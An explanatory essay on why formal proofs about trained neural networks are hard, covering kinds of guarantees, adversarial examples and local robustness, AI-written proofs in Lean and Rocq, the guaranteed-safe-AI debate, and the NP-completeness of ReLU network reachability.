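# Why formal proofs of neural network behaviour are hard: logical verification, statistical guarantees and overparameterisation

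## What a guarantee about a neural network can say

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks recognise images and speech, generate text and help to steer vehicles. For some conventional software, engineers can go beyond testing to formal verification, by proving through logic or exhaustive computation that the program meets its specification on every input covered. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to be used in a proof. For trained networks, proofs this strong exist only for narrow properties. Researchers can mostly establish only claims about probabilities, or about what happens as the amount of data or the size of the network grows without bound. These different kinds of claim can sound alike when summarised, and distinguishing them requires checking which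 cases "every" includes and what any probability is calculated over.

### Networks, parameters and data

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ is the list of the network's adjustable values, called parameters. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

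*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two small networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units, one output and 13 parameters. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the network returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to roughly approximate the same function, but these three results do not show how large its error is on other inputs, and reading the 13 parameters does not help much either.

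The running example is a larger network from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), trained to read handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It gives each of the ten digits a score, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The network has two layers of 100 units between input and output, and 89,610 parameters in total.

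Nobody picks 89,610 numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and a set of labelled examples, the training data; MNIST, the standard collection of digits, supplies 60,000. A loss function L measures how far the output for an image lies from its label, and training tries to make the average loss over the m examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Gradient descent calculates the direction in which a small change of θ lowers this average fastest, moves θ a short way in that direction, and repeats. Most training methods are variations on it. The digit network made no errors on its training images after training.

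People want the network to make few errors on other images. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set out the usual way to make this precise. They assume that the training examples and the images the network will process later are all drawn independently from a probability distribution D over pairs of image and label. The true error R(f) is the probability that the network misreads a new draw from D. Since D is unknown, developers can't calculate R(f), so they estimate it by counting mistakes on test data, which are labelled examples not used in training. The digit network misread 1.64% of its test images. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source.

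### Three forms of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set:

for every x in X, f(x; θ) satisfies φ.

For the digit network, X might contain all images that differ from a particular picture of a seven by at most 0.01 in any pixel, and φ might require that "seven" gets the highest score. A program that settles such claims is called a verifier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how a verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X that violates φ, and proves the property by showing that none exists. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. Many fast verifiers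 are sound but incomplete. They use bound propagation to calculate intervals certain to contain the network's outputs over all of X, and return "unknown" when the intervals are too wide to decide.

A proved property holds for every input in X, but the proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside X, such as the same seven moved two pixels to the left. The proof also doesn't help if φ fails to express what people wanted. We can't use the natural specification, that the network should answer "seven" for all pictures of sevens, because nobody can write down which lists of 784 numbers are pictures of sevens. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that anyone who could write the definition would probably not need the network.

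A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability, on data drawn in a stated way:

with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the error R(f) is at most ε.

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, a standard inequality, which Petersen and Zech use for their simplest bound, puts the true error of a fixed network within 1.4 percentage points of its test error. The observed test error of 1.64% therefore supports the claim that the digit network's true error is at most about 3.0%. The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of test images. The true error is fixed, but in up to one draw out of twenty the test error differs from it by more than 1.4 points.

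Even when the claim is correct, it allows the network to misread three images in a hundred, and these errors need not be spread evenly. If 2% of images show a seven with a crossbar, a network that misreads all of them can still satisfy the bound. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that statistical methods may miss rare events. It also notes that statistical results are hard to combine with traditional proofs about the software around an AI component, because the component may still err, even if rarely.

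The claim also depends on D staying the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Petersen and Zech give the example of predicting coffee quality from past ratings. If the person who compiled the ratings never buys coffee under one euro, the predictor learns nothing about cheap coffee. This does little harm while that person uses it, since they will rarely ask about cheap coffee. But if someone with less money uses the predictor, the old error bound no longer applies, even though neither the predictor nor the coffee has changed. Similarly, a new scanner could change the digit network's inputs so that its error bound no longer applies.

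*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that a worst-case guarantee holds only for inputs in X, much as a statistical one holds only for inputs drawn from D. This seems right, but the two limits differ in practice. When X has an explicit formula, a computer can check whether an incoming image lies in it, whereas one can rarely tell from a single image whether it came from D.

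An asymptotic guarantee concerns what happens as some quantity grows without bound:

as n tends to infinity, the error R(fₙ) tends to a limit R*.

Here n may be the number of training examples or the width of the network (the number of units in a layer), and fₙ is the network that training produces at that size. The best possible limit is the Bayes risk, the lowest error that any function could reach under D. For digits it is probably above zero, because some people's fours look like other people's nines. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022) proves that an explicit class of infinitely wide and deep networks, trained by gradient descent, reaches this optimum for any distribution. The outputs of infinitely wide and deep networks can shrink towards zero on every new input, which makes them useless for predicting a quantity such as a price. They can still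 be used to choose between two classes, since the sign of a very small output can still be correct.

The limit means that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is some N such that R(fₙ) is at most R* + ε whenever n is at least N. The theorem need not give N, and N may depend on the unknown D. A digit network with 100 units per layer and 60,000 training images could misread half of all digits without contradicting any statement of this form. Petersen and Zech's definition of a generalisation bound also covers finite sample sizes. It requires a function κ(δ, m) that tends to zero as m grows. For every sample size m, the difference between training error and true error must be at most κ(δ, m) with probability at least 1 − δ.

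Published claims do not always make clear whether a guarantee is absolute or probabilistic. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examined guarantees for cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by computers) and found that words for uncertainty, such as "probability" and "distribution", made up only 14.1% of the mentions it counted. When a guarantee is a fixed bound, readers often cannot tell whether it means, for example, that the machine will never collide or that it will collide with probability at most ε.

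### The trained network and the training procedure

A guarantee can be about a fixed network, meaning f with one particular list of 89,610 numbers, or about the training procedure that turns a set of examples into such a list. Repeating the procedure with other examples or other random starting values produces different numbers.

Verification and testing concern the fixed network. A verifier works from θ, regardless of how training produced it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that machine learning offers no formal guarantee about the resulting behaviour, and that verification tries to supply one afterwards. Testing does not require θ, so it can be used on a model whose internals are hidden. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) counts this as a main advantage of statistical verification, which estimates from samples whether a network stays below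 a risk threshold, though the result is only as good as the sampling. Further training changes θ, so a proof about the old θ no longer applies unless it covered a neighbourhood of parameter values that includes the new one. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* considers proofs that hold for every θ within a distance r of the starting point.

Generalisation theory mostly concerns the training procedure. In Petersen and Zech's definition, the probability 1 − δ ranges over draws of the training sample, and the bound must hold for every distribution D and for all functions in the class at once (uniform convergence). It must cover all functions at once because training selects a function that fits the sample, while the inequality used for test data applies only to a function fixed before the sample is drawn. Applying that inequality to the training data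 can therefore give a false bound. With 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, it allows a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. The digit network made no training errors, so its true error would have to be below 0.6%, yet it misread 1.64% of the test images.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues found such examples by taking an image x and a wrong label l and searching for the smallest change r such that the network assigns l to x + r and x + r is still a valid image. They could solve this problem only approximately, but for every network and image they tried, they obtained a misclassified image that people could hardly distinguish from the original.

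The digit network shows how this is compatible with a low test error. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. Testing the network with random noise would therefore have missed these failures, even though there was one close to every training image.

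Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and someone changes each input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, then every change raises the sum, and the total increase is εmn. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the increase is about 0.55 for 784 inputs and about 105 for the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Layers with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so the real growth is slower. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, which is consistent with noise being harmless in the earlier experiment.

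The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that altering a photograph of a panda, with ε matched to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, changed a network's answer from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. On digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, a network with an error of about 1% on ordinary images misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones. Training on altered images as well reduced this to 17.9%, but that figure is for one method of attack, and a different method might fool the network more often.

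Training does not seem to be the sole cause either. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with random, untrained weights. They proved that a single step of gradient descent on the input flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a vector and d is its number of entries (for 784 pixels, √d is 28). The probability is over the random weights, and the proof requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

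Local robustness is the property that rules such examples out around one input x₀:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′; θ) = argmax f(x₀; θ).

The argmax is the position of the highest score, which is the network's answer. The distance ‖x′ − x₀‖ may be the largest change in any pixel, the Euclidean distance or the sum of all the changes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call local robustness the most widely studied property in the field. It is attractive because the formula needs only a picture and a radius, not a definition of a seven, and because it excludes a kind of failure that random testing had missed. Goodfellow and colleagues justify some choices of ε by arguing that a classifier should not react to differences so small that a camera or file format discards them. A single radius will not suit every image, however. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*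 (2017) notes that a picture deep inside the region of one label should tolerate larger changes than a picture near the border with another.

The formula only compares the network's outputs near x₀ with its output at x₀, so a network that misclassifies x₀ can be robust and still wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's version avoids this by requiring the network to output the correct class of x₀, which a person must supply.

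Each proof covers one neighbourhood, which, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out, leaves the network's robustness on all other inputs open. A useful network cannot be robust around every possible x₀. Any image can turn into any other through a chain of small steps, so a network that never changed its answer within a distance ε would have to give the same answer to everything. Definitions of global robustness must therefore allow the label to change somewhere, or restrict which inputs count. Global robustness is also far harder to check; *CAMUS* (2019) calls the task intractable and says this is why work had concentrated on local robustness. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead defines a robustness risk, the probability that an input drawn from D violates a chosen robustness condition. A bound on that risk can be worst-case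 within each neighbourhood and statistical across the images at their centres.

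## Why methods that verify software do not carry over to trained networks

The digit network's last step is a short piece of ordinary software that returns the position of the highest score. An engineer can prove that this program works on every list of scores and, with more effort, that the code for the layers multiplies and adds correctly. These proofs would not show that a picture the network labels as a seven shows a seven, because the label depends on the trained parameters.

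### A proof about a short loop

The program that finds the highest score fits in seven lines:

```
best = 0
i = 1
while i < n:
    if s[i] > s[best]:
        best = i
    i = i + 1
return best
```

Here s[0] to s[n−1] are the scores, "best" is the position of the highest score so far, and i is the next position to look at. The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that n is at least 1 and every score is a number. The postcondition, which must hold when it ends, is that s[best] ≥ s[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1. The proof connects the two through a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the computer arrives at the "while" line:

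1 ≤ i ≤ n, 0 ≤ best < i, and s[best] ≥ s[k] for every k from 0 to i − 1.

The invariant holds at the start, when i = 1 and best = 0, because it then reduces to s[0] ≥ s[0]. Each pass through the loop preserves it. If s[i] > s[best], best becomes i, whose score is higher than the old best score and therefore higher than every score before it. Otherwise, s[best] is already at least as high as s[i], and best does not change. Either way, the invariant now covers one more position, and i goes up by one to match. The loop must stop because n − i falls by one on every pass, and when i reaches n, the invariant implies the postcondition.

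Ten 32-bit scores can form 2³²⁰ different lists, about 10⁹⁶, and this argument covers every list that meets the precondition. The precondition matters because computers represent results like 0/0 with a special value, and every "greater than" comparison with that value is false. If s[0] holds this value, the program returns 0 whatever the other scores are.

An invariant is inductive if every pass through the loop preserves it. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues explain in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that one can check an inductive invariant without examining the rest of the program. Finding one is harder, and no algorithm can do it for every program.

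Proofs of parts also combine into a proof of the whole. Suppose another program reads a postcode by running the network on five images and calling the loop each time. The proof about the postcode program relies only on the loop's precondition and postcondition, so an engineer can replace the loop with a faster version that meets the same conditions without changing that proof. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave the general rule that if program A always leads from condition P to condition Q, and program B from Q to R, then A followed by B leads from P to R. Twenty if-statements in a row allow 2²⁰ paths, more than a million, but a proof that uses this rule, with a suitable condition between each statement and the next, has to cover only forty branches.

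### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few projects could do the work such proofs require for large programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports how much work two famous ones took. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, the language of a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). The seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

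Language models have cut this labour sharply. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes how AI agents, supervised by a researcher, produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs from a standard algorithms textbook in a few weeks.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a much larger proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude turned a simplified version of Wiles's proof into one that Lean, another proof assistant, could check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof for years, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's version follows a 1995 exposition rather than the modern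 argument he was using, so only the formal checking was new.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a run of about eleven days produced a proof with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers accepted it. Humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib, Lean's community library, would accept.

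Early attempts went badly because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic writes that the agents succeeded with a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements and stored the proofs in separate files. This let an agent build on a theorem using only its statement, much as the postcode program builds on the loop.

The following month, Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in actual use. The work began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for crashes. As the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина explains in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash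 under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. The work also uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

Anthropic doesn't claim that these libraries are free of bugs. Each proof covers only its stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and all the proofs are about single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a modelled Linux environment. A decoder that returned the wrong picture without crashing could satisfy a specification of this kind.

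A shortage of people who can write proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for organisations that can pay for the computing (the Fermat proof took about six billion tokens of model output). But in both projects, people could state beforehand what to prove. The argument that networks are different has three premises. First, a proof needs a specification, and none exists for "is a cat" or "is harmless". Second, a short proof needs the system to have parts that are meaningful on their own, and nobody has documented training that produces such parts. Third, a proof about the world needs a correct model of the world.

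### The missing specification

Pictures of cats are as hard to specify as pictures of sevens. "Harmless" is even harder to specify, because it depends on more than the network's output. A nurse and a poisoner may ask for the same fact about a sedative, so a specification would have to describe who is reading the answer and what they will do next, as well as the text of the answer.

Even for software, much of the remaining work is in stating precisely what to prove. The cryptography company Succinct found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that when Claude wrote the proofs, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. No proof can show that a formal statement matches what its author meant, so somebody has to read it. For a full cryptographic protocol, that can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean.

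An experiment with known bugs suggests how much a specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 old logic bugs, each of which violates some rule the software should follow. Using informal correctness proofs, the model found 8 bugs when it had to infer the rule and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. This probably overstates the value of a specification, because supplying the exact rule that each bug broke also hinted at where to look. The 8 bugs found without the rule show that a model can sometimes work out what code is for, but it had readable source code, whereas a trained network consists mostly of unlabelled numbers.

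Some networks have precise specifications. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead" can be defined as a range of numbers.

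Learned database indexes are an even clearer case. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes models trained to predict where a key lies in a sorted list. After training, a program can run the model on every stored key and record the largest error. If there are a million keys and the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, searching the 201 places around it is certain to find any stored key, in about 8 steps instead of 20, so the exhaustive check proves that the index meets an exact specification.

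So the premise does not hold for all networks. In both examples, though, the network replaces a lookup table or a search through a sorted list, which people could already describe exactly. People usually use networks for tasks they can't describe this way. The ACAS Xu properties also specify only part of what the system should do, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in situations they do not cover.

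### Parts without a documented meaning

In the loop, "best" means the position of the highest score so far, and the invariant is just a statement of that. A unit in the first layer of the digit network computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and nobody has recorded what a high value means or whether it means anything.

A verifier can calculate a range for each unit, but separate ranges don't capture how the units depend on each other. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each lies between 0 and 1, so the separate ranges show only that their sum is between 0 and 2. The sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1, because the two units are never positive together. A programmer who built this pair deliberately could have noted that beside the code. In a trained network, the verifier must find such relations itself or split the problem into cases, with each ReLU either on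 or off. The digit network has 200 ReLUs, which gives up to 2²⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁶⁰. Many of them can't occur, but the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network.

A proof may not need parts that people understand. Probably no one has read all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, yet Lean accepts it. Perhaps a model could invent invariants for a network too, but Claude's agents were following a route that mathematicians had already published, and no such outline exists for a trained network. A short proof may not exist either, since training lowers the error on examples without favouring weights that are easy to reason about. Research on recovering structure from weights might supply some of the missing parts. The lack of understandable parts seems to me a better explanation of why proofs about networks grow so long than an argument that they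 are impossible.

### Models of the world

A proof about a program doesn't cover the program's environment unless it includes a model of that environment. Suppose engineers prove that a car's controller always brakes fully when an obstacle comes within 30 metres. At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs v²/2a = 25 metres to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the proof is correct.

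Software proofs also depend on models. The proofs about the 123 libraries assume that the processor and Linux behave as modelled, but hardware sometimes doesn't. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which violates the assumption that memory keeps what a program stored there. Still, manufacturers build processors to a written design, and the gap between model and chip is usually small, whereas nobody has a comparable document for roads, patients or crowds.

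Engineers can respond by pessimistically assuming a deceleration of only 3 m/s². The controller must then start braking earlier, about 67 metres away, and the proof covers the wet road too, but it still fails on ice. The proof also assumes that the car knows where the obstacle is. If that information comes from a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, the engineers need a specification of "pedestrian", which they don't have.

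### Checking the output instead of the network

Some tasks don't require a proof about the network, because a small program can check each answer. Claude is a network without a proof of correctness, but this doesn't weaken the Fermat proof, because Lean checked it. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that AI models may hallucinate nonsense when writing proofs, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

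People then have to trust the checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, about a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced in November 2026, acknowledges that Lean has had bugs. However, Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, exists in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. People must also make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched Mathlib's.

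The same approach can help the digit network if what it reads contains some redundancy. For example, the last digit of a 16-digit payment card number is chosen to make a certain weighted sum of the digits divisible by ten. With an error rate of 1.64% per digit and independent errors, the network would misread at least one digit on about 23% of cards. Misreading a single digit always breaks the divisibility rule, so checking the sum catches every card with exactly one error. If wrong readings are spread evenly over the other digits, it also catches about eight in nine of the cards with two errors, which leaves undetected errors on about 0.3% of cards. Real errors are probably not independent, since someone who writes one odd seven tends to write several, so the true figure could be higher.

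This approach avoids the problem of meaningless parts because the checker never looks inside the network. It still needs a rule that a program can test, and no such rule exists for "is harmless". It also needs a safe fallback when an answer fails, such as asking a person to read the card, and it does not guarantee that the network will often produce an acceptable answer.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

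Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that basing all of AI safety on proofs is the only way to control AI much more capable than people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. AI would write programs together with proofs that they meet human requirements, and secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. For neural networks, they propose extracting what a network has learned into an ordinary program and verifying that program instead.

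In 2023 this plan depended on AI becoming able to write long proofs, which the results of 2026 make far more credible. Extracting a program from a large network remains much more speculative.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be probabilistic, for instance that harm occurs with probability at most ε. This bound is calculated within the world model, so it does not account for the chance that the model is wrong. The British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its director.

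Clark Barrett, who worked on *Reluplex* and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since co-founded a company that uses AI to verify software. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes the company's aims but cautions that someone must first write the specification, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model that a proof would need. He argues that proofs work on systems with fully stated rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. Even with such rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a proof to apply. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in the human body. The proofs of 2026 do not answer this objection, because neither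 a theorem about integers nor a crash-free library required a model of biology or human behaviour.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist at Anthropic, made a related criticism in a comment on the framework. He argued that safety properties cannot be proved because they are statements about the world, not about mathematical objects. He recommended the literature on systems safety, which studies accidents as failures of whole systems, including the people and organisations that run them.

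Omohundro replied to the critics that proofs need not rule out every physical failure. Engineers can bound the probability of failures, limit the damage they cause and make them harder for attackers to exploit. This goal is more modest than the title of his paper with Tegmark might suggest, and it can sometimes let engineers avoid the hardest modelling. They might prove, for instance, that the software of a DNA synthesiser accepts only sequences on an approved list, without modelling the human body. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences belong on the list, and the proof would not cover a synthesiser built without the restriction.

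## How hard exact verification is in theory

When a network does have a precise specification, as the collision-avoidance networks for drones do, a computer can in principle always determine whether the network meets it, but this may take too long. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method is fast on every ReLU network. Such theorems don't show that neural networks are impossible to verify, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for that much stronger claim.

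### A patchwork of linear functions

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern lists the state of every ReLU in a network. Once the pattern is fixed, the layers only multiply by constants and add, so the network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and these regions together cover the input space.

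The small network in Bollig's notes that returns the larger of two numbers computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is x₁ if the first ReLU is active and x₂ otherwise. Three ReLUs allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but several never occur, because x₂ and −x₂ can't both be positive.

Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 4. Since x₂ is never negative here, the last two terms are simply x₂ and 0, and only the first ReLU is undecided. If it is active, a counterexample must satisfy

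x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ 5, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4,

which is impossible. If it is inactive, x₂ would have to be at least 5 and at most 4. Two short lists of inequalities thus prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

Finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, or showing that none exist, is a linear programme. Computers solve these in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty is the number of patterns. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified in *Reluplex* have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion linear programmes per second, checking them all would take more than 10⁷³ years.

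### Turning a logical formula into a network

Theorists study the search for a counterexample as the reachability problem, which is to decide whether a network has an input that meets one list of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. Checking the digit network's local robustness around a picture of a seven means solving nine such problems, one for each other digit, to see whether any picture within the allowed distance gives that digit a score at least as high as the score for "seven".

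NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues stated that reachability is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

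Katz and colleagues used the offending input itself as the certificate. This left a gap, because a real number can have infinitely many digits and they had not shown that an input that can be written briefly always suffices. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. For an ACAS Xu network, this is a list of 300 bits, and checking it takes one linear programme. The problem therefore becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

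The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into reachability. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A formula with two variables is enough to show the translation:

(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B).

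For each variable, the network has an input between 0 and 1 (a for A, b for B), where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each clause becomes one ReLU that acts as a penalty. Its input is 1 minus the sum of the clause's members, with "not A" counted as 1 − a. The three penalties are ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). When the inputs are 0 or 1, a penalty is 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. A clause with three members works the same way, so "A or B or not C" becomes ReLU(c − a − b).

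Fractions would spoil this. At a = b = ½ all three penalties are zero, although ½ is not a truth value. A second gadget therefore rewards inputs for being far from ½:

ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½).

The reward for each input a is its distance from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is 0 or 1. The network's output y is the sum of the rewards minus the sum of the penalties. With n variables, the target for y is n/2 (1 for two variables), which y can equal only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero.

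| a | b | Rewards | Penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The output reaches 1 only at a = 0 and b = 1, so the formula is true exactly when A is false and B is true.

Adding the clause "A or not B", with penalty ReLU(b − a), rules out this last possibility. Let u = a − ½ and v = b − ½. The four penalties now add up to |u + v| + |u − v|, which is twice the larger of |u| and |v|. The rewards add up to |u| + |v|, which is never more than the total penalty, so the output never exceeds 0 and cannot reach 1. This is a small formal verification of a network, and it also proves that no choice of A and B satisfies the formula.

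Formulas with two members per clause, like this one, are easy to solve by other means, and the hardness comes from clauses with three. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m ReLUs in a single layer, so translating it into a network is quick. A verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

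The other weak point in the original proof was the gadget meant to force inputs to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues gave it a small tolerance, and Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues later fixed this in their own way.

Restricting the networks doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when every weight and bias is limited to three values (0, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number). The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLUs, and shows that reachability is in NP for every piecewise linear activation function.

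A counterexample gives a short certificate that a property is false, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every true property. Most theorists believe none exists. If they are right, then in any proof system the shortest proofs of some true properties grow faster than any power of the network's size. An AI model that writes proofs quickly would still have to write out those long proofs.

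### Rounded numbers and unbounded inputs

A problem can be hard and still be decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer, however long it takes. Bollig shows that verifying ReLU networks is decidable for every specification in linear real arithmetic, a logic that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". This logic can express much more than reachability, for example that two networks always give the same answer on a region, or that a loan decision never depends on the applicant's gender.

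These results assume exact arithmetic. Real computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, and developers often quantise networks, which means storing the weights with even fewer. Limited precision makes the set of inputs finite, so a computer could in theory try them all. But the digit network has 256⁷⁸⁴ (about 10¹⁸⁸⁸) possible 8-bit images, which is too many to try in practice. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete with linear specifications. Their formula gadgets need only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, which even very coarse formats represent exactly.

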